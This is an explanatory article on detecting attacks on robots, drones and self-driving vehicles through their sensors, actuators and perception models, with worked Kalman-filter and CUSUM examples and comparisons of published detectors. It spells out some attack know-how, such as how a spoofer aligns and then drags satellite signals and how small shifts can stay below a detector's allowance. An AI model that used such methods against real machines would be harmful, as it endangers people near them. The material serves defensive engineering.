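# Detecting attacks on AI-controlled robots and vehicles through their sensors, actuators and model inputs

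## Attacks, faults and anomalies in a machine controlled by AI

Robots, drones and self-driving vehicles act on what their sensors measure. An attacker can steer one without touching it by falsifying those measurements, altering the commands to its motors, or placing in front of its camera a pattern that its AI model misreads. Attack detection is the engineering of monitors that detect such interference early enough for the machine to stop safely. It builds on the long-standing practices of monitoring machines for broken parts, from control engineering, and networks for intruders, from computer security. Physical machines present a difficulty of their own, because a worn bearing, an icy street and a hostile radio transmitter can all produce the same abnormal reading.

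### Round the control loop

Software on a small delivery robot combines raw measurements from a satellite receiver, wheel sensors, a camera and an inertial unit (which measures acceleration and rotation) into a state estimate, its best guess at the robot's position, heading and speed. A perception model, usually a neural network, finds the kerb and pedestrians in the camera images. A planner picks a path, a controller turns the path into wheel speeds and steering angles, and the actuators (motors, brakes and steering units) carry out those commands. The robot's movement changes what its sensors measure next, and the cycle repeats. On a drone, the stabilising controller in the PX4 autopilot runs 400 times a second, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of sensor attacks on cars, ground robots and drones.

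Sensors are the most studied point of attack. Spoofing means feeding a sensor a false signal that it registers as genuine. Xu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, an earlier survey with the same short title, describe the control loop using sensor inputs $z_t$, system states $x_t$ and control outputs $u_t$, and trace how a false $z_t$ affects $u_t$. Some attacks do not involve the planner, as when fake inertial data destabilises a drone and brings it down. Others act through the planner, as when small, continuous shifts in GPS position lead a vehicle to the wrong destination. A few go round the loop more than once. For example, false inertial data can trigger needless motion compensation in the camera, which blurs the image and causes the perception model to mislabel what is in it. An engineer who inspected only the perception model would then miss the original cause.

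An attacker can also intervene between the controller and the actuators. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, list injection on the CAN bus, the shared wiring over which a vehicle's computers exchange messages. The brakes may then receive a command that the controller never sent, even if every sensor is accurate.

The model input is the remaining entry point. A sticker on a road sign can cause the network to misclassify the sign even though the camera works correctly and the image accurately shows the scene. An adversarial perturbation is a change to a model's input chosen to cause a wrong output, and an adversarial patch is its printed or projected form.

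Both surveys of sensor attacks assume a machine with separate modules. Xu and colleagues left out systems in which a single model turns sensor data directly into control commands, because they considered these mostly academic in 2022. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues now describe an industry trend towards them. The typical example in robotics is the vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions. Such a model may not provide a list of detected objects or a planned path, so a monitor has fewer intermediate outputs to check.

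A false measurement does not necessarily cause a crash. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack on lidar, the sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, in which the attacker fakes a vehicle ahead to make a car brake. To force hard braking directly, the fake vehicle must appear close to the car, but faking one less than 5 metres away remains difficult against modern sensors and robust detectors. A more practical attack fakes a moving vehicle at medium range over many frames. The car's prediction module then extrapolates the fake vehicle's motion into a collision course, and the planner brakes hard.

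### Attack, fault, anomaly and distribution shift

An *attack* is a change to a machine's sensor signals, commands or model inputs that is intended to mislead or misdirect it. A *fault* is a component's unintended failure to meet its specification. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions a machine meets and those for which engineers built and tuned its models. It can occur even when every component works correctly. An *anomaly* is a departure from modelled normal behaviour, whatever its cause. A monitor can observe only the anomaly, and attacks, faults and distribution shift are possible explanations for it.

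When a robot drives between tall buildings, signals reflecting off them can make its satellite position jump three metres sideways. *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airline trade association IATA, lists such reflection among the causes of degraded satellite navigation, along with jamming, spoofing and solar storms. The receiver is working and nobody has interfered with it, so the jump is an anomaly caused by neither a fault nor an attack, although a person with a transmitter could have produced the same jump. If the engineers tested the robot only in open streets, the jump is also a case of distribution shift.

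On ice, a robot's wheels turn but the robot barely advances. The wheel sensor counts the turns correctly, so a technician who tests it will find nothing wrong. The software's assumption that each turn of the wheel moves the robot a fixed distance no longer holds.

The sticker on the road sign is harder to classify as an attack, because that depends on who put it there and why. A band's promotional sticker that happens to make the network misread a stop sign does the same damage as one an attacker designed to do so. The pattern may hint at intent, but the camera images don't show how the sticker got there.

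A worn motor, which is a fault, delivers less torque than the controller commands. An intruder on the vehicle's network who cuts every torque command by a tenth produces the same sluggish motion, so a monitor that measures only motion cannot tell the attack from the fault. A monitor that also compares the command the controller sent with the command the motor received might be able to tell them apart.

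Calling an anomaly an attack is an inference that depends heavily on how common the other explanations are. Suppose that reflections disturb a robot's position once a day and a spoofer comes within range once a year. If the two leave the same trace, about 365 in 366 alarms come from reflections, however good the detector is at catching both. IATA tells airlines to rule out equipment failure before they report an outage to the authorities as interference. The absence of an alarm also does not prove that there is no attack, because the lowest grade of error intensity in Zhang and colleagues' scheme covers errors that nobody can observe or tell apart from benign faults.

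A robot with a wrong position estimate should slow down whatever the cause, so the distinction between an attack and a fault hardly matters in the first second after an alarm. It matters afterwards because it affects which sensors the robot can still rely on. For example, a second identical satellite receiver protects well against the random failure of one receiver, but gives almost no protection against a transmitter that sends false signals to both.

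### Spoofing and jamming

Jamming drowns a signal in noise, so the receiver loses it. Spoofing replaces the signal with a false one, so the receiver keeps producing positions, but they are wrong. Software can notice jamming at once because the measurements stop, and the remaining problem is how to carry on without them. Spoofing is harder to detect because the receiver still delivers measurements in the usual format and with the usual confidence. IATA rates spoofing the greater safety risk because jamming is typically immediate and noticeable to a crew.

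Satellite navigation is an easy target. Its signals are about as strong as a couple of light bulbs and travel more than 20,000 kilometres, so a modest transmitter on the ground can overpower them (Hunt, 2026, *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*). A crude takeover is obvious immediately. When spoofing hit a British air force jet over Estonia in 2026, its transponder suddenly placed it 300 kilometres away, over a lake near St Petersburg, moving at 11 kilometres an hour, which is too slow for a jet in flight. The flight data appear in Correio Braziliense's *A guerra invisível que está confundindo sinais de GPS* (2026), which carries a BBC World Service investigation. A careful spoofer instead starts with signals aligned to the genuine ones, raises the power until the receiver follows them, and only then shifts the calculated position.

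Definitions of spoofing differ on whether it requires an attacker. The UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) ties the word to a hostile party in *Electronic / Electromagnetic Counterspace Capabilities*. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, uses it more widely. Its satellite navigation manual lists seven classes of spoofing, summarised in *ICAO EUR/NAT Briefing on GNSS RFI* (Niknejad, 2026). Two are unintentional: repeaters that rebroadcast genuine signals with a slight delay, and stray signals from faulty or misconfigured equipment. Two are collateral, misleading aircraft that the transmission was not aimed at. The last three target the aircraft. The wider definition suits a monitor better, because the receiver's error can be identical in all seven classes.

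Niknejad warns that after a false signal ends, a receiver can seem to have recovered while false satellite data and timestamps remain in its memory, and that position errors can then return hours later. A warm restart often preserves the bad data; only a full power cycle or cold restart guarantees recovery.

### Why cryptography does not settle the matter

A digital signature lets the recipient check who sent a message and whether anyone changed it on the way. If a vehicle's motor accepts only commands signed by the controller, an intruder with access to the wiring cannot forge them without the key.

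Signing a sensor's measurements does not reveal attacks on the physical signal, because the attacker alters that signal before there is a measurement to sign. When an attacker fires laser pulses at a lidar, the lidar correctly measures when the light arrives and can sign that measurement with a valid signature. The same applies to a magnet beside a compass, sound that shakes an inertial unit, and a sticker in front of a camera. In each case, the sensor is genuine and accurately reports what reached it, but the software draws the wrong conclusion about the world.

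Satellite navigation is a partial exception, because the signal is a message from a known sender. Civil GPS carries no authentication, which Xu and colleagues identify as the weakness that spoofers exploit. Europe's Galileo system has signed its navigation messages since July 2025, and Niknejad expects international aviation standards for the service in 2029. These signatures stop attackers from inventing satellite data but protect much less against a transmitter that rebroadcasts the genuine signal, as two of the manual's classes of deliberate spoofing do. The receiver calculates its position from when each signal arrives, so a slightly delayed copy can change that position while still carrying a valid signature.

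### What an attacker may know and control

Claims about a detector mean little without a description of the attacker it was tested against. Research on sensor spoofing usually assumes, as Xu and colleagues describe, an outsider who cannot reach into the machine, change its settings or install software, and who can only alter the surroundings or interfere with the sensor data. To inject commands, an attacker needs some access to the vehicle's internal network. Changing the pixels of a camera image after capture also requires access to data inside the machine, but an attacker can place a sticker where the camera will see it with access only to the street.

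An attacker's knowledge of a machine can vary independently of their access to it. They may know nothing about its software (black-box), part of it (grey-box) or all of it (white-box). For detection, knowledge of the detector matters most. An adaptive attacker knows the detector and designs the attack to evade it, so testing only against attackers who don't know the detector exists makes the test easier to pass.

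Zhang and colleagues also grade the attacker's control over an injected error by precision (how exactly the attacker can set it) and continuity (whether it holds in every frame or only in some). An attack that succeeds in fewer than 90 per cent of frames gets at most a medium grade for continuity, although the vehicle's own object tracking can fill the gaps and make the false object persist. The grades are expert judgements rather than measurements, but they are useful for considering whether an attacker could sustain a laboratory result against a moving machine.

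An attacker does not need much money to attack satellite signals. Xu and colleagues give the price of a full simulator as $20,000 to $50,000, and they cite a demonstration against autonomous vehicles in which a pen-sized radio costing $223 worked from 40 metres away.

### What has happened in the field

Satellite-navigation interference is routine in several regions, and the best figures come from aviation. IATA's recorded flight data, which do not depend on crews choosing to report, show 28.1 losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. Signal loss is the usual sign of jamming; IATA is still developing a measure of spoofing. UNIDIR estimates that spoofing in civil aviation rose 500 per cent between January and August 2024, as cited by Gaur in *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns*.

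The BBC investigation cites later counts from SkAI Data Services, a private firm, which recorded 17,243 spoofing cases in the Baltic region in 2024 and 59,447 in 2025. In the Persian Gulf, 99 flights reported spoofing in February 2026 and 5,381 in March, after war with Iran broke out on 28 February. The Baltic count more than tripled from 2024 to 2025, while IATA's global loss rate barely changed. These figures are compatible because they measure different things over different areas, so a single number for "GPS attacks" is unclear unless the measure and area are specified.

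Attributing an attack is slower and less certain than detecting it. Latvia's Civil Aviation Agency reports that the ICAO Assembly reviewed evidence from six EU states and concluded that Russia had violated the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) offers only competing inferences about the source of the jamming over Stockholm in November 2026. A Danish naval officer pointed mostly to Russia, and an analyst suspected a ship with its tracker switched off.

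Public reports about machines without a pilot are fewer and harder to verify. *Engaging Russia in a Dialogue About Grey Zone Activities*, an opinion column from Head Topics, describes Ukrainian drones that entered Latvia, apparently because spoofing sent them off course. *From Hormuz to the cockpit* (Kassas, 2026) recounts how thieves used GPS spoofing to help steal two truckloads of tequila, but this was not a demonstrated takeover of a self-driving vehicle.

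Knowledge of attacks on lidar, cameras and inertial units comes mainly from experiments. Xu and colleagues counted 103 possible routes for sensor spoofing against robotic vehicles, 26 of which earlier work had carried out. They tested their own new methods on recorded driving data and in simulation. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues call industry practice against older, non-camera attacks, including GPS spoofing, "relatively mature". That assessment is hard to reconcile with the aviation industry's continued lack of an agreed way to count spoofed flights.

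### The delivery robot in numbers

The robot drives along the pavement at 1 m/s with 0.5 m of clearance to the kerb. Ten times a second its receiver delivers a satellite position fix. Between fixes the software predicts the position from the wheel sensors, and when a fix arrives it computes the residual, the difference between the measurement and the value predicted for it. In normal running the residual averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. Each fix moves the position estimate by one tenth of the residual:

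$$r_k = z_k - \hat{p}_k^-, \qquad \hat{p}_k = \hat{p}_k^- + 0.1\,r_k$$

Here $z_k$ is the fix, $\hat{p}_k^-$ the predicted position and $\hat{p}_k$ the corrected one. An ordinary residual of 0.1 m shifts the estimate by a centimetre. The robot steers by the estimate, so if the estimate drifts towards the buildings, the controller steers it towards the kerb.

In the earlier example of a three-metre jump between tall buildings, the residual is 30 standard deviations, ignoring ordinary noise. With no monitor to reject the fix, the estimate moves 0.3 m. If a brief reflection caused the jump, the following fixes are good and pull the estimate back, so the error is about 0.1 m a second later. If a spoofer caused it and holds the false position, the second fix increases the error to 0.57 m, which is more than the clearance, although the robot takes longer to move that far. The two cases are identical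 at the first fix and stay identical for as long as the reflection lasts, which may be many seconds along a glass façade.

Wheel slip on ice and satellite spoofing can produce the same residual. If the robot advances at 0.8 m/s on ice while its wheel sensors indicate 1 m/s, the predicted position runs ahead by 2 cm between satellite fixes, and the residual settles at 0.2 m, with the satellite position behind the predicted one. If the road is dry but a spoofer drags the satellite position backwards at 0.2 m/s, the residual grows by the same steps and settles at the same value, with the same sign. No test on this residual alone can tell whether the wheel sensors or the satellite fixes are wrong, but a camera that watches the ground pass beneath the robot could.

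## Comparing measurements with what physics predicts

The delivery robot covers 10 cm between satellite fixes, so a fix three metres from the last one is almost certainly wrong. Physics-based attack detection extends this reasoning to smaller errors and to every sensor that measures motion. Software predicts each measurement from the machine's last estimated state and its commands. It raises an alarm if the difference between the prediction and the measurement, called the residual, is too large or stays large for too long. *Physical Invariant Based Attack Detection for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2021 survey by Akowuah and Kong, bases this method on the premise that a vehicle's motion follows "immutable physical laws". For example, if a vehicle is rolling downhill with its brakes off, a satellite receiver that shows it standing still is wrong.

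### Predicting the next measurement

A motion model takes the machine's current state and its commands and returns the state a moment later. For four-wheeled vehicles engineers often use the bicycle model, which merges each pair of wheels into one. Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020), in *SAVIOR*, write it as

$$\beta = \arctan\!\left(\frac{l_r}{l_f+l_r}\tan\delta\right),\quad \dot{x} = v\cos(\psi+\beta),\quad \dot{y} = v\sin(\psi+\beta),\quad \dot{\psi} = \frac{v}{l_r}\sin\beta,\quad \dot{v} = a$$

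The commands are the steering angle $\delta$ and the acceleration $a$. The state consists of the position $(x, y)$, the speed $v$ and the heading $\psi$. The distances from the centre of mass to the front and rear axles are $l_f$ and $l_r$, and $\beta$ is the angle between the vehicle's heading and its direction of travel.

Suppose the delivery robot's axles are half a metre apart with the centre of mass midway between them, and the controller commands 10 degrees of steering at 1 m/s. Then $\beta$ is about 5 degrees and the heading should change by 20 degrees a second. If the gyroscope measures no rotation, something is wrong with the gyroscope, the steering or the tyres' grip.

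The software never has the exact state to start from. A Kalman filter therefore keeps an estimate $\hat{x}$ together with a covariance matrix $P$, which describes how uncertain the estimate is, and updates both in two steps. The prediction step is

$$\hat{x}_k^- = f(\hat{x}_{k-1}, u_{k-1}), \qquad P_k^- = F_k P_{k-1} F_k^{\top} + Q$$

Here $f$ is the motion model, $u$ the commands, and $F_k$ the matrix that carries a small error in the old state over into the new one. $Q$ adds uncertainty for whatever the model omits, such as slight wheel slip. The filter then predicts the measurement, $h(\hat{x}_k^-)$, and forms the residual and its expected covariance:

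$$r_k = y_k - h(\hat{x}_k^-), \qquad \Sigma_k = H_k P_k^- H_k^{\top} + V$$

The measurement is now $y_k$ (for the robot, its satellite fix), $H_k$ converts errors in the state into errors in the measurement, and $V$ is the covariance of the sensor noise. The correction step moves the estimate by part of the residual:

$$K_k = P_k^- H_k^{\top}\Sigma_k^{-1}, \qquad \hat{x}_k = \hat{x}_k^- + K_k r_k, \qquad P_k = (I - K_k H_k)P_k^-$$

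The plain Kalman filter requires $f$ and $h$ to be linear. The bicycle model contains sines and cosines, so it needs the extended Kalman filter (EKF), which recomputes $F_k$ and $H_k$ each cycle as the slopes of $f$ and $h$ at the current estimate. The EKF works well when the motion changes little between cycles, but less well in a sharp turn.

For the robot's position along one axis, each matrix is a single number. If each prediction adds an error with a standard deviation of 1 cm and the fixes have noise with a standard deviation of 9.5 cm, the filter settles at $P^- = 0.001$ m². Adding $V = 0.009$ m² gives $\Sigma = 0.01$ m², so the residual has a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The gain is $K = 0.001/0.01 = 0.1$, which is the one-tenth correction that the robot has applied so far. Poorer wheel sensors would make $Q$ and the gain larger, so a false fix would move the estimate further.

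### Testing one residual at a time

A residual of 20 cm may be alarming for one sensor and ordinary for another, so the monitor first divides it by its expected spread. For a single measurement, this gives the residual in standard deviations, $z(k) = r_k/\sqrt{\Sigma_k}$. $\Sigma_k$ grows when the position estimate is less certain, such as after a tunnel, so the same 20 cm residual then gives a smaller $z(k)$.

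For several measurements at once, the chi-square test combines the residuals into one number:

$$g_k = r_k^{\top}\,\Sigma_k^{-1}\, r_k, \qquad \text{alarm if } g_k > \tau$$

If the noise is Gaussian and the model is right, $g_k$ follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per measurement, and the engineer uses that distribution to set the threshold $\tau$. With one measurement, $g_k$ is $z(k)^2$, so $\tau = 9$ is a 3-sigma test.

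The matrix also accounts for errors that normally occur together. If two sensors' errors have a correlation of 0.8 and both residuals are +2 sigma, $g_k$ is 4.4, which is unremarkable. If one residual is instead −2 sigma, $g_k$ is 40, although neither residual is larger in size.

The robot produces 10 residuals a second, or 36,000 an hour. If they are independent and Gaussian, each has a probability of 0.0027 of exceeding 3 sigma in either direction, so a 3-sigma test raises about 97 false alarms an hour, which is too many for practical use. With a 5-sigma test, the probability falls to $5.7\times10^{-7}$, or one false alarm about every 48 hours.

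The longer interval makes small attacks much harder to detect. Suppose a spoofer keeps each false fix 0.2 m to one side of where the robot's software predicts it, which shifts every residual by 2 sigma. The 5-sigma test then triggers only if noise adds another 3 sigma in the same direction, which has a probability of 0.00135 for each residual. The alarm comes after 741 residuals on average, or 74 seconds. Each fix moves the estimate by one tenth of 0.2 m, so by then the estimate is nearly 15 m off, far more than the robot's half-metre clearance to the kerb.

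### Adding up small excesses

Every residual in those 74 seconds contained some evidence of the attack, and the 5-sigma test discarded it each time. CUSUM accumulates it:

$$S(k) = \max\bigl(0,\; S(k-1) + |z(k)| - b\bigr), \qquad \text{alarm if } S(k) > h$$

The test subtracts an allowance $b$ from every residual. The allowance must be larger than the average of $|z|$ in normal operation, so that the sum keeps falling back to zero, and smaller than the average under the attacks that the engineer wants to detect. With $b = 1.3$, the scaled residuals 0.5, 2.5, 3.1, 0.2 and 2.2 give sums of 0, 1.2, 3.0, 1.9 and 2.8, so the small fourth residual lowers the sum but does not reset it to zero.

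To find the detection delay, compute the average of $|z|$ when the attack shifts the mean by $\mu$ sigma:

$$E|z| = \sqrt{2/\pi}\;e^{-\mu^2/2} + \mu\,\bigl(1 - 2\Phi(-\mu)\bigr)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With no attack this is 0.80, so the sum drifts downwards by 0.50 per residual. At $\mu = 2$ it is 2.02, so the sum climbs by 0.72 per residual and reaches a threshold of $h = 8$ after about 11 residuals, or 1.1 seconds. (The last step usually overshoots 8, which adds up to one more residual.) The estimate has then moved about 22 cm.

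The false-alarm interval takes one more step. Find the positive number $\theta$ for which $e^{\theta(|z|-b)}$ averages exactly 1 in normal running, which means solving

$$2\,e^{\theta^2/2 - b\theta}\,\Phi(\theta) = 1$$

For $b = 1.3$ the solution is $\theta \approx 1.90$. Each time the sum leaves zero, its chance of reaching $h$ before it returns to zero is at most $e^{-\theta h}$. False alarms are therefore on average at least $e^{\theta h} = e^{15.2}$, or about 4 million, residuals apart. At 36,000 residuals an hour, that is just over 110 hours.

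| Test on the robot's residuals | Average time between false alarms | Average delay for a 2-sigma shift |
|---|---|---|
| Single residual, 3 sigma | 37 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| Single residual, 5 sigma | 48 hours | 74 seconds |
| CUSUM, $b = 1.3$, $h = 8$ | at least 110 hours | 1.1 seconds |

In every detector, a longer interval between false alarms means a longer detection delay, but how much longer depends on the detector. In CUSUM, the delay grows in proportion to the threshold $h$, while the guaranteed interval between false alarms grows exponentially. Raising $h$ from 8 to 10 delays the alarm by less than 0.3 seconds and lengthens the guaranteed interval about 45-fold, to roughly seven months of continuous driving. The one advantage of single-residual tests is speed against large jumps. The 30-sigma jump between tall buildings triggers all three tests at the first fix, and the 5-sigma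 test detects a 5-sigma shift slightly faster than CUSUM does.

The allowance also limits how small a shift the sum can reliably detect. A shift of less than about 1.2 sigma keeps the average of $|z|$ below the allowance of 1.3, so the sum does not tend to climb, and an adaptive attacker can use shifts this small for a stealthy attack.

These figures overstate the detector's performance for two reasons. The first is that they assume the attack begins at full strength. If a spoofer instead starts by sending the true position and shifts it sideways at 0.2 m/s, the residual takes about two seconds to approach 2 sigma. CUSUM detects the attack nearly three seconds after it starts, when the estimate has moved about 39 cm of the available 50 cm.

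The second and larger problem is the assumption about noise. If the true standard deviation is 0.15 m instead of 0.1 m, CUSUM's false-alarm interval falls from over 110 hours to less than a minute, and the 5-sigma test's falls to about two minutes. Dependence between residuals also causes false alarms. Reflections from a glass façade push consecutive position fixes in the same direction, and CUSUM adds up these errors as it would an attack. The formula for the false-alarm interval is only as accurate as the noise model, so an engineer who needs a reliable interval has to measure it over many hours of ordinary driving.

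### Where the motion model comes from

A poor model produces large residuals even when nothing is wrong. The engineer then has to raise the threshold to avoid false alarms, which lets larger attacks go undetected. Much of the research on these detectors is therefore about predicting motion more accurately.

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, fitted a linear model to recorded missions. The resulting equations, which they called control invariants, describe how a given vehicle with a given controller responds to its targets. An engineer chooses a template for the type of vehicle, such as a quadrotor, and a standard fitting tool finds the coefficients. For one quadrotor, the fit stopped improving after about five flights. The method doesn't require the control software's source code, because the researchers found the control loop in the compiled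 program and inserted the check there.

The check runs the model on its own for a short window, averages the squared difference between predicted and measured motion, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. At the end of each window, it clears the total and resets the model to the vehicle's measured state. For the roll angle of an IRIS+ quadrotor, the window was 2.6 seconds and the threshold was 91. Because the errors are squared, this threshold corresponds to a steady error of about 9.5 degrees.

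Choi and colleagues tested the check on 11 combinations of vehicle and control software, with four real vehicles and the rest simulated. They used code inside the control program to imitate three kinds of attack: false sensor values, false motor signals and altered controller settings. The check detected every attack, in 0.2 seconds on average. In individual trials, detection took 0.1 seconds for a disturbed inertial sensor on the quadrotor and 0.6 seconds for GPS spoofing on a rover. It took 1.1 seconds when they multiplied one of the quadrotor's control settings by six, because the altered setting took time to affect the motion.

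The check also raised no false alarms in 20 normal missions per vehicle, but at 95 per cent confidence this only rules out false alarm rates above one mission in seven for each vehicle. Pooling all 220 missions lowers that limit to about one in 74, if every vehicle has the same rate.

SAVIOR, the detector that Quinonez and colleagues built two years later, changes both the model and the detection test. Its model consists of the vehicle's nonlinear equations of motion, twelve for a quadrotor. Test flights supply only the constants in the equations, such as the mass, the moments of inertia and a rotor's thrust at a given speed. An EKF uses the equations to make predictions, and a separate CUSUM for each sensor replaces the window. The researchers argue that resetting the window discards the residuals accumulated during a weak attack, so the test detects the attack late or misses it. Their CUSUM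 adds up residuals in the sensor's own units without scaling them by $\Sigma_k$, so each sensor needs its own allowance and threshold.

SAVIOR ran on an Intel Aero drone, in a drone simulator and on a model car that follows a line with a camera. It detected a GPS attack on the drone after 0.2 seconds. On the car, it took 0.1 seconds to detect false camera images that shifted the apparent line by half a metre. SAVIOR used about 5 per cent of the drone's processor time.

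The researchers also built a version of the earlier detector, with a linear model and a three-second window, and compared the two on the drone. SAVIOR detected nearly all attacks with a false-positive rate below 2 per cent. The linear detector matched that detection rate only with a false-positive rate of about 40 per cent. Without a unit of time, it is hard to tell from such percentages how often false alarms would occur in daily use. If 2 per cent applied to each of the delivery robot's residuals, there would be 720 false alarms an hour.

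Even the nonlinear equations leave errors in sharp turns, where the EKF's straight-line approximation is poor. *AVMON* (Abdo, Malek and colleagues, 2024) keeps the EKF and adds two corrections. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate settings, tunes the filter's noise covariances on recorded drives. A neural network with three hidden layers then predicts the EKF's next error, and the monitor subtracts this prediction from the residual. AVMON also replaces CUSUM with a score that gives recent residuals more weight than old ones.

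On a cyclic track, the plain EKF had an average position error of 1.77 m and a maximum of 8.92 m. Tuning reduced these to 1.06 m and 6.46 m, and the network reduced them to 0.16 m and 0.49 m. On a straight track the plain EKF was already within 16 cm, so almost all the benefit came in the turns. The smaller error let AVMON detect smaller attacks. On a ground vehicle, AVMON detected false position shifts of less than a metre, while SAVIOR detected only those above 5 m. Averaged over the drone scenarios, AVMON raised the alarm 0.6 seconds earlier.

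Abdo and colleagues report that SAVIOR would need a false-positive rate above 30 per cent to match AVMON's sensitivity, whereas SAVIOR's own developers measured less than 2 per cent. Similarly, the linear design produced no false alarms in its developers' tests but 40 per cent false positives in the test of its successor. Each group chose its own routes, attacks and thresholds. Akowuah and Kong identify the lack of shared benchmark data and standard metrics as an obstacle to fair comparison, and these two discrepancies support their view. The reduction in prediction error is probably real, since there is a clear mechanism for it, but the percentages measured in one paper do not hold in another.

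### Learned models of normal motion

An engineer can also train a neural network on recordings of normal operation instead of using equations. A recurrent network, which keeps an internal memory as it processes a sequence, can predict the next measurement or command from the preceding ones. An autoencoder compresses its input to fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. Because it was trained only on normal data, it should reconstruct abnormal data badly, so the reconstruction error is used in place of the residual.

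*Auto-encoding Robot State against Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Rivera, Lagraa and colleagues, 2019) combined the two ideas for lidar on simulated indoor robots. The lidar produced six scans a second, each containing 720 distances, and the network processed the last 10, 20 and 100 scans in parallel. The detector raised an alarm when the reconstruction error was more than three standard deviations from its normal average. The researchers injected ten types of attack into data from two simulated buildings and tested each combination at four degrees of compression, for a total of 80 runs.

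The detector caught the attack in 59 runs. Rotating the whole scan was easy to detect, usually within 20 scans. Only the version with the least compression caught a slow attack that changed the distances slightly at each step, and it took 85 and 90 scans, or about 15 seconds. The detector missed the attack in all eight runs where it replayed one old scan with a little noise, probably because a frozen scan looks normal, like one from a stationary robot. The autoencoder received only lidar data. A motion model that also used the wheel sensors would predict that the walls should move in the scan, and the residual would grow at once.

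Rivera and colleagues chose a 3-sigma threshold to discourage false positives, but at six scans a second, independent Gaussian errors would cross it about 58 times an hour. Reconstruction errors need not be Gaussian, so the actual rate could be higher or lower.

Predicting a vehicle's behaviour with written equations requires someone who understands the vehicle and a few recorded missions to fit the constants. A learned model requires little knowledge of mechanics but far more data, which must include every normal manoeuvre. Akowuah and Kong warn that a network trained only on normal driving tends to classify a legitimate manoeuvre as abnormal if nobody performed it during data collection.

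An alarm based on physical equations is also easier to interpret because it shows which relation failed, such as the one between steering angle and rotation. A neural network's reconstruction error may reveal little about the cause. Quinonez and colleagues add that a network may learn dynamics that the real drone does not have.

Learned models are strongest where the physical equations are incomplete. AVMON's network only corrects the equations, so much of the physics is in place before training. AVMON outperformed PID-Piper, a detector that uses a recurrent network to predict the controller's output. On strongly curved drone routes, 97.7 per cent of AVMON's predictions fell within a preset error limit, compared with 85.0 per cent of PID-Piper's. On gentle routes, the figures were 99.0 and 96.4 per cent. Abdo and colleagues suspect that PID-Piper accumulates errors because it does not use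 measurements to correct its predictions along the way.

### Wind, load and wear

When a gust pushes a drone sideways, the controller tilts it back into the wind. SAVIOR's motion model receives the rotor commands but no information about the wind, so it predicts that the drone will move in the direction of the tilt. The drone stays roughly where it is, and the residual between predicted and measured motion grows. In simulation, Quinonez and colleagues found that a sustained increase in wind caused false alarms. Adding a simulated wind sensor to the model removed them, but an attacker might falsify that sensor's readings too.

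The older linear detector seems far more tolerant of wind. In Choi and colleagues' test, its error stayed small in storm-strength winds of up to 25 m/s and rose sharply only at 30 m/s. One reason may be that its model predicts how the drone responds to a *target* angle, and that response already includes the controller's resistance to wind. Another is its loose threshold. The detector does not flag a steady roll error of 9 degrees, so much of the effect of wind will raise no alarm, and neither will any attack of that size.

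A changed load causes a steadier error. For a level quadrotor, the equation for vertical motion is $\dot{v}_z = U/m - g$, with thrust $U$, mass $m$ and gravitational acceleration $g$. If a parcel adds 20 per cent to the mass, the controller must raise the thrust by 20 per cent to hover. A model that still uses the old mass then predicts an upward acceleration of $0.2g$, about 2 m/s², which never occurs. The residual lasts as long as the parcel is on board, so CUSUM accumulates it. Choi and colleagues suggest a separate model for each expected payload. A learned model has the same problem unless its training data include the load, and changing one number will not fix it.

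Wear is slower and often small enough for the allowance to absorb, but it can still make false alarms more frequent. Suppose the delivery robot's tyres have lost 2 per cent of their diameter. The predicted position runs ahead by 2 mm between fixes, and the residual settles at 2 cm, or 0.2 sigma. That is much too small to trigger an alarm by itself, but by the same CUSUM calculation it lowers the guaranteed false-alarm interval from over 110 hours to about 48. Refitting the model at regular service visits would restore the interval, but refitting it continuously while driving could let a patient attacker train the model to accept a false measurement.

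Unusual surfaces and weather affect both learned and written models. Akowuah and Kong give the example of a pothole, which briefly breaks the usual agreement between speed sensors. AVMON's network reduced false alarms in simulated wind and rain because its training data included such conditions. Abdo and colleagues acknowledge that the network may be less accurate in completely new conditions, but they expect vehicles to operate in known environments with enough training data. That is plausible for a robot on one university campus, but less so for one shipped to another climate.

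### Can an attacker get around physics?

All these detectors rely on the fact that an attacker cannot change the laws of physics. For example, an attacker with a radio transmitter cannot make a robot accelerate faster than its motors allow, so a measurement that implies such an acceleration is wrong. But the monitor can only compare the measurements it receives with a model's predictions, and both can be wrong.

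Quinonez and colleagues point out that if engineers could predict a vehicle's motion exactly from its commands, the vehicle would not need sensors to control it. Controllers use feedback because wind, friction and uneven ground make the prediction uncertain. Some residual, the difference between measured and predicted motion, is therefore always normal, and an attacker can hide a false signal within it.

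Wheel slip on ice, for example, obeys the laws of mechanics but sets off the monitor's alarm because it violates the model's assumption about grip. A person shoving the robot sideways has a similar effect, because the sensors correctly measure a motion that no command caused.

A false signal can also describe a physically possible motion. If a spoofer shifts the robot's measured position sideways at 5 cm a second, the false path breaks no physical law, because a robot on a sloping pavement could slide that way. The residual settles at 5 cm, which is half a standard deviation and well below the CUSUM allowance. Only an independent measurement of the sideways motion, such as one from a camera, could show that the path is false.

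Some attacks leave the robot's motion consistent with what physics predicts. When a sticker causes the perception model to misread a road sign, the planner issues a bad command, the robot carries it out exactly, and the residual stays near zero. Choi and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks on computer vision. The car in the SAVIOR experiment detected false camera images only because the line's position jumped by half a metre, which the car's steering could not have caused.

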